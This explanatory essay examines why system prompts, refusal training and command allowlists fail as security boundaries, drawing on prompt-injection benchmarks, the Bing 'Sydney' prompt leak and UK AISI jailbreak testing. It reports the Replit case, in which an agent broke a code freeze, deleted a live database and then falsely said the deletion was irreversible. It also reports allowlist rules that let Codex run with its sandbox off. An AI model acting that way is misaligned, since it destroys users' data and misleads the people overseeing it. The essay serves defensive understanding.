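Both documents describe how a model should behave, but neither is a program that the model runs. To teach the behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks in which a high-ranked message sets a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program checks whether the answer obeys it. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages to provoke a violation, tried them on the model in training and used the results to revise them. The model in training earned a reward whenever its answer obeyed the rule. Some tasks penalised needless refusals, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing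 every request that mentions a password.

OpenAI doesn't promise that its models will follow the chain of command. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of how the models behave. Models can fall short of it for several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere. OpenAI treats training that teaches the wrong behaviour as a serious bug. It may fix the bug by changing either the model or the Model Spec, whereas editing the description of a security boundary doesn't normally repair a breach.

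When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the service drops part of it, tending to keep the newest and most relevant messages. The user may not know which parts remain, and a dropped instruction has no effect, whatever its rank.

### How well models keep to the order

GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, was among the first models trained on the instruction hierarchy. After a weekend of tests, the security researcher Johann Rehberger concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary", as quoted by Willison in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*.

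Models have improved a good deal since then, but unevenly. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 2,323 conflicts on 32 model configurations, five times each. In some, a user asked the model to break a rule in its system prompt. In others, a tool's output contained an instruction that the user had not authorised. These are some of the rates at which the models kept to the higher-ranked instruction:

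| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's scores show that a model can resist pressure from its user and still follow instructions in a web page, so testing an assistant only by arguing with it can miss this weakness.

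Compliance also varied widely with the kind of rule. Models stayed on a permitted topic 97.1% of the time, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. They obeyed a ban on a single tool 89.5% of the time. The closest match to the bank's rule is a limit on what the model may put into a tool call, such as which recipient it may name. Models kept those limits 91.5% of the time on average.

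Some of these failures had nothing to do with rank, because the models also failed 3.4% of the system prompt tests that contained no conflict. But the user had only one turn and the attacks did not adapt to the model's replies, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often. The three researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, but they describe their method in enough detail for others to check it.

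Two studies of open-weight models suggest that the system message's higher rank sometimes has little influence on which instructions a model follows. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of opposing instructions, about matters such as language and format. It compared how often a model followed an instruction in the system message with how often it would have followed it if both instructions had been in the user's message. Three models followed the instruction more often when it came from the system message, two showed no difference, and the other three, two Llama models and a small Qwen, followed it less often.

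*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) analysed almost 1.9 million replies from 14 models and found that the order of the text, as well as its role, affected which instructions the models followed. When one message contained two conflicting lines, every model usually followed the first. In tasks that involved tools or writing files, the models followed a policy less often when it was at the start of the system message than when it was at the start of a labelled user message. By contrast, a Unix file's permissions have the same effect wherever a program requests the file.

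Training does help. Guo and colleagues' method raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against human testers who adapted their attacks from 63.8% to 88.2%. The drawbacks were modest. People liked the new model's answers slightly less, and its handling of conflicts between system and developer messages did not improve.

Wizwand's *Instruction Hierarchy Robustness on Human Red-teaming IH-Challenge*, a page that collects benchmark scores, reports that each attempt by human testers on the trained model succeeded only 0.4% of the time. But the testers made about 52 attempts on each task and eventually broke 11.7% of the tasks. A separate monitor that inspected the model's answers reduced that share to 7.1%.

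### Neither a secret nor a control

Developers who put a rule in a system prompt often want to hide that rule as well. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, warns developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* against treating the prompt as a secret or relying on it to enforce security.

According to OWASP, the leak itself is not the real risk. An attacker can work out most of an assistant's rules just by using it and watching how it answers. The harm comes from what the developer put in the prompt, or failed to put anywhere else:

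- **Credentials.** If the prompt contains a password for a database, whoever reads the prompt can use the password. The developer should keep it in a system that the model can't access directly.
- **Roles and permissions.** A prompt that describes what an administrator may do gives an attacker a useful map. The greater problem is an application that lets the model decide who is an administrator.
- **Limits.** OWASP describes a bank's chatbot whose prompt gives a limit of $5,000 a day on transactions and $10,000 on loans.

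OWASP says that attackers who learn these limits can bypass them, but that is true only if the limits exist solely in the prompt. Banks tell customers their daily limits, and customers still can't exceed them if the payment system enforces them. OWASP's own advice supports this reading, since OWASP tells developers to enforce critical controls outside the model, in a predictable and auditable way. Where an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with the least privilege its task requires.

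The best-known leak happened in February 2023, within days of Microsoft announcing a chatbot for Bing. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got the chatbot to print its instructions through ordinary conversation. They included its internal name, Sydney, an order not to disclose that name, and a statement that its rules were confidential. Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine. The instructions contained no password, so the leak was mainly an embarrassment, but it showed that the secrecy rule had not worked. Microsoft's current policy, which does not treat a revealed system prompt as a vulnerability, is consistent with that experience.

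Since August 2024, Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps. Publishing a prompt is safe only if nothing important depends on keeping it secret, so publication is a good discipline. A developer who would be alarmed to see a prompt made public has probably put something in it that belongs elsewhere.

### The transfer limit in the payment service

The bank could put its limit of 5,000 in the payment service instead of the system prompt. When the model requests a transfer, the harness passes the service an amount and a recipient. The service takes the customer's identity from the login session, looks up the limit for that account and compares the amount with it, so it refuses a transfer of 8,000.

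| | Limit in the system prompt | Limit in the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| What applies the rule | The model, as part of predicting text | A comparison in code |
| What can affect the result | Everything in the conversation, including attached files | The amount, the account and the stored limit |
| Same request, same result? | Usually | Yes |
| What the bank can do after a failure | Reword the prompt or change the model, then test again | Correct the code |

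The service never receives the conversation, so neither a persuasive customer nor instructions planted in an invoice can change the rules it applies. To enforce a daily limit, it can also add up the payments already made from the account that day, while the model has access only to the conversation.

If the service accepted the customer's identity from the model's text, the model could name someone else's account, and the service would become a confused deputy like the Tymshare compiler. The limit caps the loss from a fraudulent payment but doesn't detect the fraud, so an injected instruction could still send 4,900 to a thief.

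Alpay and Alpay express the benefit of a separate check as a multiplication. If the model requests a forbidden action with probability *p*, and the check wrongly lets such a request through with probability *r*, the action happens with probability *p* × *r*. If the check correctly compares the transfer amount with the limit, *r* is zero, and the bank is safe from oversized transfers even if an attacker controls the model completely and *p* is one.

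Payment services have bugs too, but their failures differ from a model's in more than degree. A bug in the comparison is a particular mistake that a programmer can find, reproduce and remove, and the code is short enough to check in full. When a model breaks its rule, the bank can reword the prompt or change the model, but it can't list the other inputs that would still make the model break the rule.

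### One failure in a thousand

Suppose the model in the bank's assistant obeys the limit 99.9% of the time. This works well for honest customers, because few ask for more than the limit and the model refuses nearly all who do. An attacker, however, can keep trying. If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. It reaches 50% after roughly 700 tries and 63% after 1,000.

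Anthropic reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker has 100 attempts and can learn from earlier failures. The benchmark tests prompt injection rather than customers disputing a limit, but the defence in both cases is a learned tendency to give some text priority over other text.

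Adaptive attackers did worse than the 9.5% predicted by treating attempts as independent, probably because some targets are much weaker than others. If 95 of 100 targets never give way and the other five give way on 2% of tries, the average success rate for a single try is 0.1%, but an attacker who tries each target 100 times would break only about four of them. Older results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, whereas independent attempts would have given 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

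The low average is only partly reassuring for the bank, because a few deployments could still be breached quite reliably, and the bank's assistant could be one of them.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing, so a developer can't apply a score from one setting to another. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

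### The Replit deletion

An AI agent can break a rule in its prompt even when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that hosts programming tools. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin recovered the data.

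Lemkin had stated the freeze as a user, so this was not strictly a system prompt failure. The mechanism was the same because the freeze existed only as text in the model's input. The agent could still delete the database, and no software outside the model enforced the freeze.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on an application would no longer change its customers' data. It also promised a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code, and an easier way to restore backups. These measures either limit what the agent can do or make its mistakes reversible. A more strongly worded instruction would have been much easier to add, but Replit could not have guaranteed that the agent would follow it.

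### What system prompts do well

System prompts are still useful. A developer can write one in an afternoon, change it without retraining the model, and give the same model a different job in each product. Occasional failure does little harm for most of what developers ask, such as staying on topic or not insulting a competitor. The models in McCauley and colleagues' tests complied more than 96% of the time.

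Prompts can also make a model safer. Anthropic found that safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with having no system prompt. The wording of a rule also matters. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override its rule, average compliance with the system prompt rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Adding a mandatory scripted refusal produced a lower score of 85.0%, partly because the model then also had to use the right script to pass the test.

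Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions since 2025. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous version. Still, 129 independent tests without a failure are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers can try scenarios that were not tested. Anthropic says that system prompts and training affect only what an agent tends to do, not what it can do.

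The bank should therefore keep the sentence about 5,000 in its assistant's prompt even after it moves the limit into the payment service. A customer who asks for too much will usually get a polite explanation and the number of a branch instead of an error message.

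## Refusal training relied on to withhold dangerous help

The bank's assistant would probably decline to help a customer write a computer virus even if its system prompt never mentioned viruses, because it learned to decline during training, before the bank used it. Developers introduced refusal training to make their assistants well-behaved. Some now depend on it, along with other safeguards, to keep dangerous skills from people who would misuse them.

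### How developers train a refusal

In its first stage of training, a language model learns only to continue text, so it may well answer a request for a threatening letter by writing one. Developers then usually combine several methods to make a refusal more likely.

Developers often start by having people write good replies to many kinds of request, including polite refusals of harmful ones. Training then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make such replies more likely.

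Most people find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write a perfect one. Developers therefore have the model write two replies to the same request and ask a judge to choose. A separate model learns to give each reply a score *s* that predicts the judges' choices, usually with this formula:

probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*(B) − *s*(A)))

If a reply that declines to write the threatening letter scores 2 points higher than one that writes it, the formula predicts that judges will prefer the refusal about 88% of the time. Developers then train the assistant to write replies with high scores. They also have to penalise needless refusals, as in training on the instruction hierarchy.

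Developers can also write down the principles they want judges to apply and have a model do much of the judging, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns the company's written safety rules and reasons about them before it answers.

Refusal training, like a rule in a system prompt, makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A model that has learned to refuse one request usually refuses similar ones too, even when their wording never appeared in training. This makes the method useful, but nobody can list the wordings for which it fails.

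### From good manners to a condition of release

Refusal training at first aimed to make a chatbot behave as a decent person would in the same job. A help desk worker, for example, answers most questions but won't write a threat or explain how to cheat a pensioner. When an early chatbot failed to refuse, its maker was embarrassed, but the user rarely learned anything dangerous that they couldn't have found with a search engine.

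Refusals became a security matter as models gained skills that few people have. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the best models had overtaken biologists with PhDs on open-ended biology questions. It also says that non-experts who used such models had almost five times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

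In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic hoped to offer all its users models with the same level of skill once it had safeguards that could "reliably prevent misuse". On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that it described as "safe for general use".

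OpenAI took a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking skill. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its safeguards.

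Each company thus had a model with dangerous skills, and the model's safeguards had to do much more than keep a chatbot polite. Their quality helped determine when the public could use the model.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim for their safeguards

Neither company relies on refusals alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) includes training the model to decline among several safety mechanisms, "each of which alone does not provide perfect defense". OpenAI also describes its refusals as one layer of several. Between them, the two companies add these:

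- Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check requests and replies during the conversation and can block them.
- Offline monitoring looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for this purpose, including that of business customers.
- Account checks change how the model treats particular users. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers higher risk.

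OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets through has fallen from 41% to 8.5%. Because the tests use jailbreaks, these figures don't measure how often the model would answer someone who simply asked for help with a crime.

The argument for adding a classifier uses the same multiplication that Alpay and Alpay used for separate checks. If a harmful request gets past the refusals 8.5% of the time and a classifier misses 5% of those, about 0.4% get past both. But the 5% is invented, and an attacker can look for a request that gets past both layers. A classifier can also be wrong because, unlike the bank's payment service, it has to judge what text means.

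In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. It expects someone will eventually find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. It aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or resource-intensive to develop, and to catch the ones that succeed.

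The companies sometimes sound more confident in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with each model. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic describes safeguards that "block its ability to perform tasks in high-risk domains". OpenAI is more careful about Astra, saying it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" to permit a release, which leaves room for some attacks to succeed.

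### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had released only to trusted partners. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic suspended both models for all users.

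Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

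Anthropic therefore fixed a bypass it considered minor, although it had never promised that its safeguards would stop every jailbreak. It made the fix in a classifier, which a developer can retrain without changing the main model.

Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale, from 0 to 4, for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. In the draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors.

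Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The severity of a jailbreak thus depends on what else attackers can use, even if the model's answer is the same.

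Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. This is still a weaker commitment than Microsoft's for Windows security boundaries, because Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to work.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

UK AISI tests safeguards by having its experts pose as attackers. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The forbidden answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

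The best safeguards had nevertheless become much harder to defeat. UK AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

This progress was uneven because developers had concentrated on biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

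A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The developer's investment in safeguards seemed to matter much more.

In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with the right software needs fewer hours of expert work, so those hours may become a less useful measure of safety. That spring, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test.

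Fable 5 held up better, at least in a short test. SC Media reported that UK AISI took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, its testers also got the model to take several malicious steps with tools, but did not get it to complete a long malicious task. UK AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

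For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then measured their robustness by estimating how many dollars an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

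| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one covering every subject tested, or $24 for cyber attacks alone |

FAR.AI says the two best results are "not a certificate of safety". Its estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and it found an expert could discover about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. UK AISI's testers are experts who invent new attacks, so they could make progress against Fable 5 where FAR.AI's software had failed. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others.

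Even so, the gap between the models is too large to dismiss. Someone who can't get dangerous help from Fable 5 can try Grok, so strong safeguards on one model protect the public only when less protected models can't give the same help.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can cheaply train the refusals away. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model is less able to give dangerous help. UK AISI found in October 2026 that this worked for open models that work with proteins, but that further training might undo it.

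A developer can also switch refusals off. OpenAI did so when it gave UK AISI "helpful-only" models for safety testing, and it partly switched them off for a hacking evaluation in 2026.

### What the wording of a request can't show

Better training can't solve every problem with refusals, because a model can't verify who sent a request. Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to break into its network before a criminal does. The tester asks a model for help exploiting a flaw in the hospital's software. A criminal could send the same request.

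If 1,000 people send that request and 990 of them are honest testers, a model that always answers will help 10 criminals, and one that always refuses will turn away 990 testers. Training on the wording cannot separate the two groups. The model could ask for an explanation, but a criminal can claim to work for the hospital. The bank's payment service avoided this problem by taking the customer's identity from the login session.

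Anthropic calls work *dual use* when it could help both attackers and defenders. In its account of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic acknowledges that for much security work, the difference between legitimate and harmful use is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The classifiers can't determine either, so they sort requests by how dangerous the work usually is.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers are meant to do |
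|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, developing exploits | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow it, apart from occasional mistakes |

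The hospital's tester falls into the high-risk category. Anthropic recognises that such work is part of a security professional's day, but blocks it anyway.

A developer can learn more about a user by looking beyond a single request. Somebody who asks an innocent question today may have asked about attacking a hospital yesterday, so OpenAI has given its monitoring systems more context for users it considers high risk. This may reveal a careless attacker, but OpenAI still can't tell from it whether a security tester has the hospital's permission.

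### Deciding who gets the capability

The alternative is to check people before they get the dangerous capability. Anthropic does this by releasing one model under two names. The public gets Fable 5, while selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers get Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of life scientists a version with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same two-part release.

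Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5, which is available to the public, automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It does the same with some requests that look like attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. Users learn of the switch and still get a reply, which is often more useful than a refusal.

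Routing risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 also limits what an attacker can get, even if they persuade it to cooperate, because it can't give help beyond its abilities. But routing depends on a classifier recognising the request as risky, so an attacker who gets past the classifier still reaches the stronger model.

OpenAI restricts Astra in a similar way. It planned to offer the model's advanced cyber skills first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The hacking scores OpenAI published for Astra come from the Daybreak Blue version and don't represent what an ordinary customer can do.

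Ordinary software can enforce a list of approved customers by checking the account, so clever wording can't add anybody to the list. This makes vetted access a better candidate for a security boundary than a refusal. It still has the weakness of ambient authority, since a thief who takes over an approved account gets the same access as its owner. The developer may also approve the wrong people, or reject a competent researcher who has no well-known employer.

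Vetting every user of a popular product would be much harder. When the government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to block everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Checking whether each user has a legitimate reason to study a virus would take far more work.

People may also get a restricted capability from another source. In October 2026, UK AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, a developer gains less by restricting access to the original tool.

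### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a jailbreak that only slightly widens what the classifier allows will usually yield something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

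Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early finding that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model. Some users had complained that earlier filters blocked too much, and Anthropic's representative, Penn, accepted that the new ones would also block some harmless requests at first.

The average doesn't show how unevenly the classifiers affect users. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write letters may never notice them, but at launch Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Researchers in those fields were paying for a model they often couldn't use for their own subject. Patients asking about symptoms or lab results could run into the same restriction.

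Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic evidently thought it could answer most of the affected questions safely, which suggests the original restriction was far too broad. The restriction may still have been reasonable for the first few weeks, when Anthropic knew less about how people would use Fable 5.

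The new classifier introduced in the June repair stopped the technique in the Amazon report but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that don't appear to involve security. These interruptions can also weaken security if they prevent a defender from finding a flaw before an attacker does.

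### A habit or a layer of defence

Sceptics can reasonably argue that refusal is a trained tendency that people mistake for a security boundary. A model refuses because training made that response likely, and UK AISI's experts had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested by the end of 2025. Even a perfectly consistent model would have to guess whether the hospital's tester was honest. On this view, a company that releases a dangerous model because it usually refuses to do harm is making the same mistake as an administrator who relies on chroot to confine a superuser.

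Defenders of refusal training can answer that the developers never presented it as a security boundary. They combine it with classifiers and monitoring, publish figures for how often it fails and expect some attacks to succeed. Most people who ask for something harmful won't spend seven hours or $14,000 to get it. A safeguard can therefore prevent a lot of misuse even if it can't stop an expert, although neither UK AISI nor FAR.AI measured how many attackers give up.

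The defenders' view is closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI have written about their safeguards, and the measurements support it for the best-protected models. But Anthropic also told the public that Fable 5 was "safe for general use", and people who read only that phrase could easily expect more than the company had promised.

How much protection is enough also depends on how much harm one person could do. A safeguard that stops 99 of 100 people who want help with a scam prevents most of the harm, but that rate is inadequate if the one person it misses could start an epidemic. Restricting access makes most sense for capabilities that could cause harm on that scale, even though it also hinders honest researchers.

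UK AISI makes the more modest argument that safeguards gain time for defenders. The cost of building a model with a given skill has fallen quickly, so other developers will eventually offer the same skill with weaker safeguards or none. Until then, strong safeguards on the leading models provide what UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". Project Glasswing uses that time to let the makers of critical software search for flaws with the help of Mythos before attackers have an equally capable model.

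## Command and tool allowlists

Refusals and classifiers depend on a model's judgement of what a request means. With a command list, ordinary software checks each command against the list before the agent's harness runs it, and the same command always gets the same answer. This makes the list more like the bank's payment service than a system prompt. But the payment service directly checks the amount of money the bank wants to limit, while a command list checks the names of commands when the user wants to limit what they do.

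### Restricted shells and sudo rules

Unix administrators ran into this difference long before AI agents existed. A *shell* is the program that reads a user's typed commands and starts other programs. To limit a user to a few programs, an administrator can set up a *restricted shell*, which typically stops the user from changing directory or starting programs outside a chosen set. These restrictions apply only to the shell itself. Many text editors, mail readers and similar programs have a *shell escape*, a convenience that lets people run a command without closing the program. If a permitted program has a shell escape, the user may be able to start an ordinary shell from it.

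The same weakness is more serious in sudo, whose chroot option caused the 2025 flaw, because the permitted programs may run as the superuser. An administrator writes a policy that lists the commands each user may run, or that permits everything and then subtracts certain commands, such as shells. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, a copy of sudo's own manual, warns that subtraction is "generally not effective" and calls the resulting restrictions "advisory at best". The policy blocks a program by name, so a user can get the same effect by running a copy under another name.

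Administrators still wrote sudo rules that allowed every command except a few. Absolute OpenBSD's *The Biggest sudo Mistake* calls this a popular method that trips up even experienced people. In 2008 an administrator complained to sudo's mailing list that a rule meant to allow everything except three commands was allowing everything. Chris replied in *Negation problems* that such rules are hard to write and "prone to clever abuse by knowledgable users".

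A policy that lists only the permitted commands is much better, and follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. It still controls only which program starts. According to the sudo manual, a program that sudo has started "is free to do whatever it pleases", including starting other programs. Sudo can check these against the policy or block them all, but some software then stops working properly, and sudo still can't restrict which files a shell reads and writes. Administrators could avoid permitting any program with a shell escape, but so many programs have one that this is often unworkable.

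When a user needs to edit one protected file, the manual recommends having sudo make a temporary copy, open it in an editor that runs with the user's ordinary permissions, and copy the changes back. A shell escape from that editor gives the user no additional permissions, so the administrator doesn't need to know everything the editor can do.

### What coding agents' lists are for

Coding agents have command lists mainly to save time. Users who must approve every step soon get approval fatigue, so the harness lets routine commands skip the prompt. OpenAI (2026) reports that its own engineers using Codex allow common harmless commands without approval and block or review specific dangerous ones, so that the agent can "move quickly through ordinary engineering tasks".

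Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, agrees that a list is a good way to reduce interruptions, but objects that the harness can't determine what a command will do from its name. The effect can depend on the command's options, the folder it runs in and the settings it reads. A command that normally displays a file may have an option that overwrites one. The agent may also have changed a setting in an earlier step, which the check on the command doesn't take into account.

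Users weaken allowlists further by writing rules that are too broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) examined how people inside OpenAI used Codex. A sizable minority had permitted every command that began with the name of one programming language's interpreter. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so this rule lets Codex do nearly anything the user could do. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the sandbox and the prompts switched off.

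These users worked for the company that makes the agent, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with prompts. People write a rule when a prompt has just interrupted them, and a broad rule prevents more interruptions than a narrow one.

### What the vendors promise

Cursor is a code editor built around an AI agent, and Gemini CLI is Google's command-line agent. Like Claude Code and Codex, they check the agent's actions against rules that the user or an administrator can change. Their makers describe those rules quite differently.

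| Product | What a command rule matches | What happens to a permitted command | What the maker says about the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The text of the command, with wildcards | It runs without a prompt | A rule that blocks a command or asks first "isn't a security boundary around the program" |
| Codex | The first words of the command | It runs outside the sandbox without a prompt | They are experimental |
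| Cursor | Actions on the user's allowlist | It runs without a prompt | They give "deterministic behavior" |
| Gemini CLI | The start of the command, or a pattern in it | It runs without a prompt | The checks are "designed to be secure and flexible" |

Anthropic gives the clearest warning about these rules. Claude Code applies them, so nobody can change them by persuading the model. But a rule covers the way Claude usually writes a command, and may not match the same program started another way. Anthropic calls rules that try to limit a command's options "fragile". It calls rules that keep the agent's built-in tools from reading certain files "best-effort", and those rules don't cover a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic tells users who need a firm limit to turn on the sandbox, which the operating system enforces.

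The University of Vermont gives its staff similar guidance, but adds that users can widen some of the sandbox's limits. They can't undo an administrator's rule that blocks Claude Code's own tools from accessing a file. The rule is therefore better protection against a user who loosens the settings, while the sandbox is better protection against a program that tries to get around them.

The lists do more than simple string matching. A forbidden command can be attached to a permitted one, so Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all split simple chains of commands and check each part. Claude Code asks the user if it can't work out a command's structure, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex treats a complicated script as a single command, so a rule that permits one part doesn't permit the whole. These are good fail-safe defaults against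 attached commands, but they don't help when the permitted command is itself harmful.

A mistaken rule has greater consequences in Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which limits what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. A rule that permits a command affects both, so a user who only wants to avoid a prompt also lets the command run outside the sandbox. Users can attach examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule. This can catch a badly written pattern, but not a mistaken belief about what the command does.

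Cursor's allowlist is harder to classify. According to Docker, Cursor's documentation described the list as best-effort and warned that bypasses were possible. Cursor's *Run Modes* contains no such warning about the list and recommends it to people who want predictable behaviour from a few trusted actions. The list is predictable in that the same command gets the same decision each time, but that decision can be wrong.

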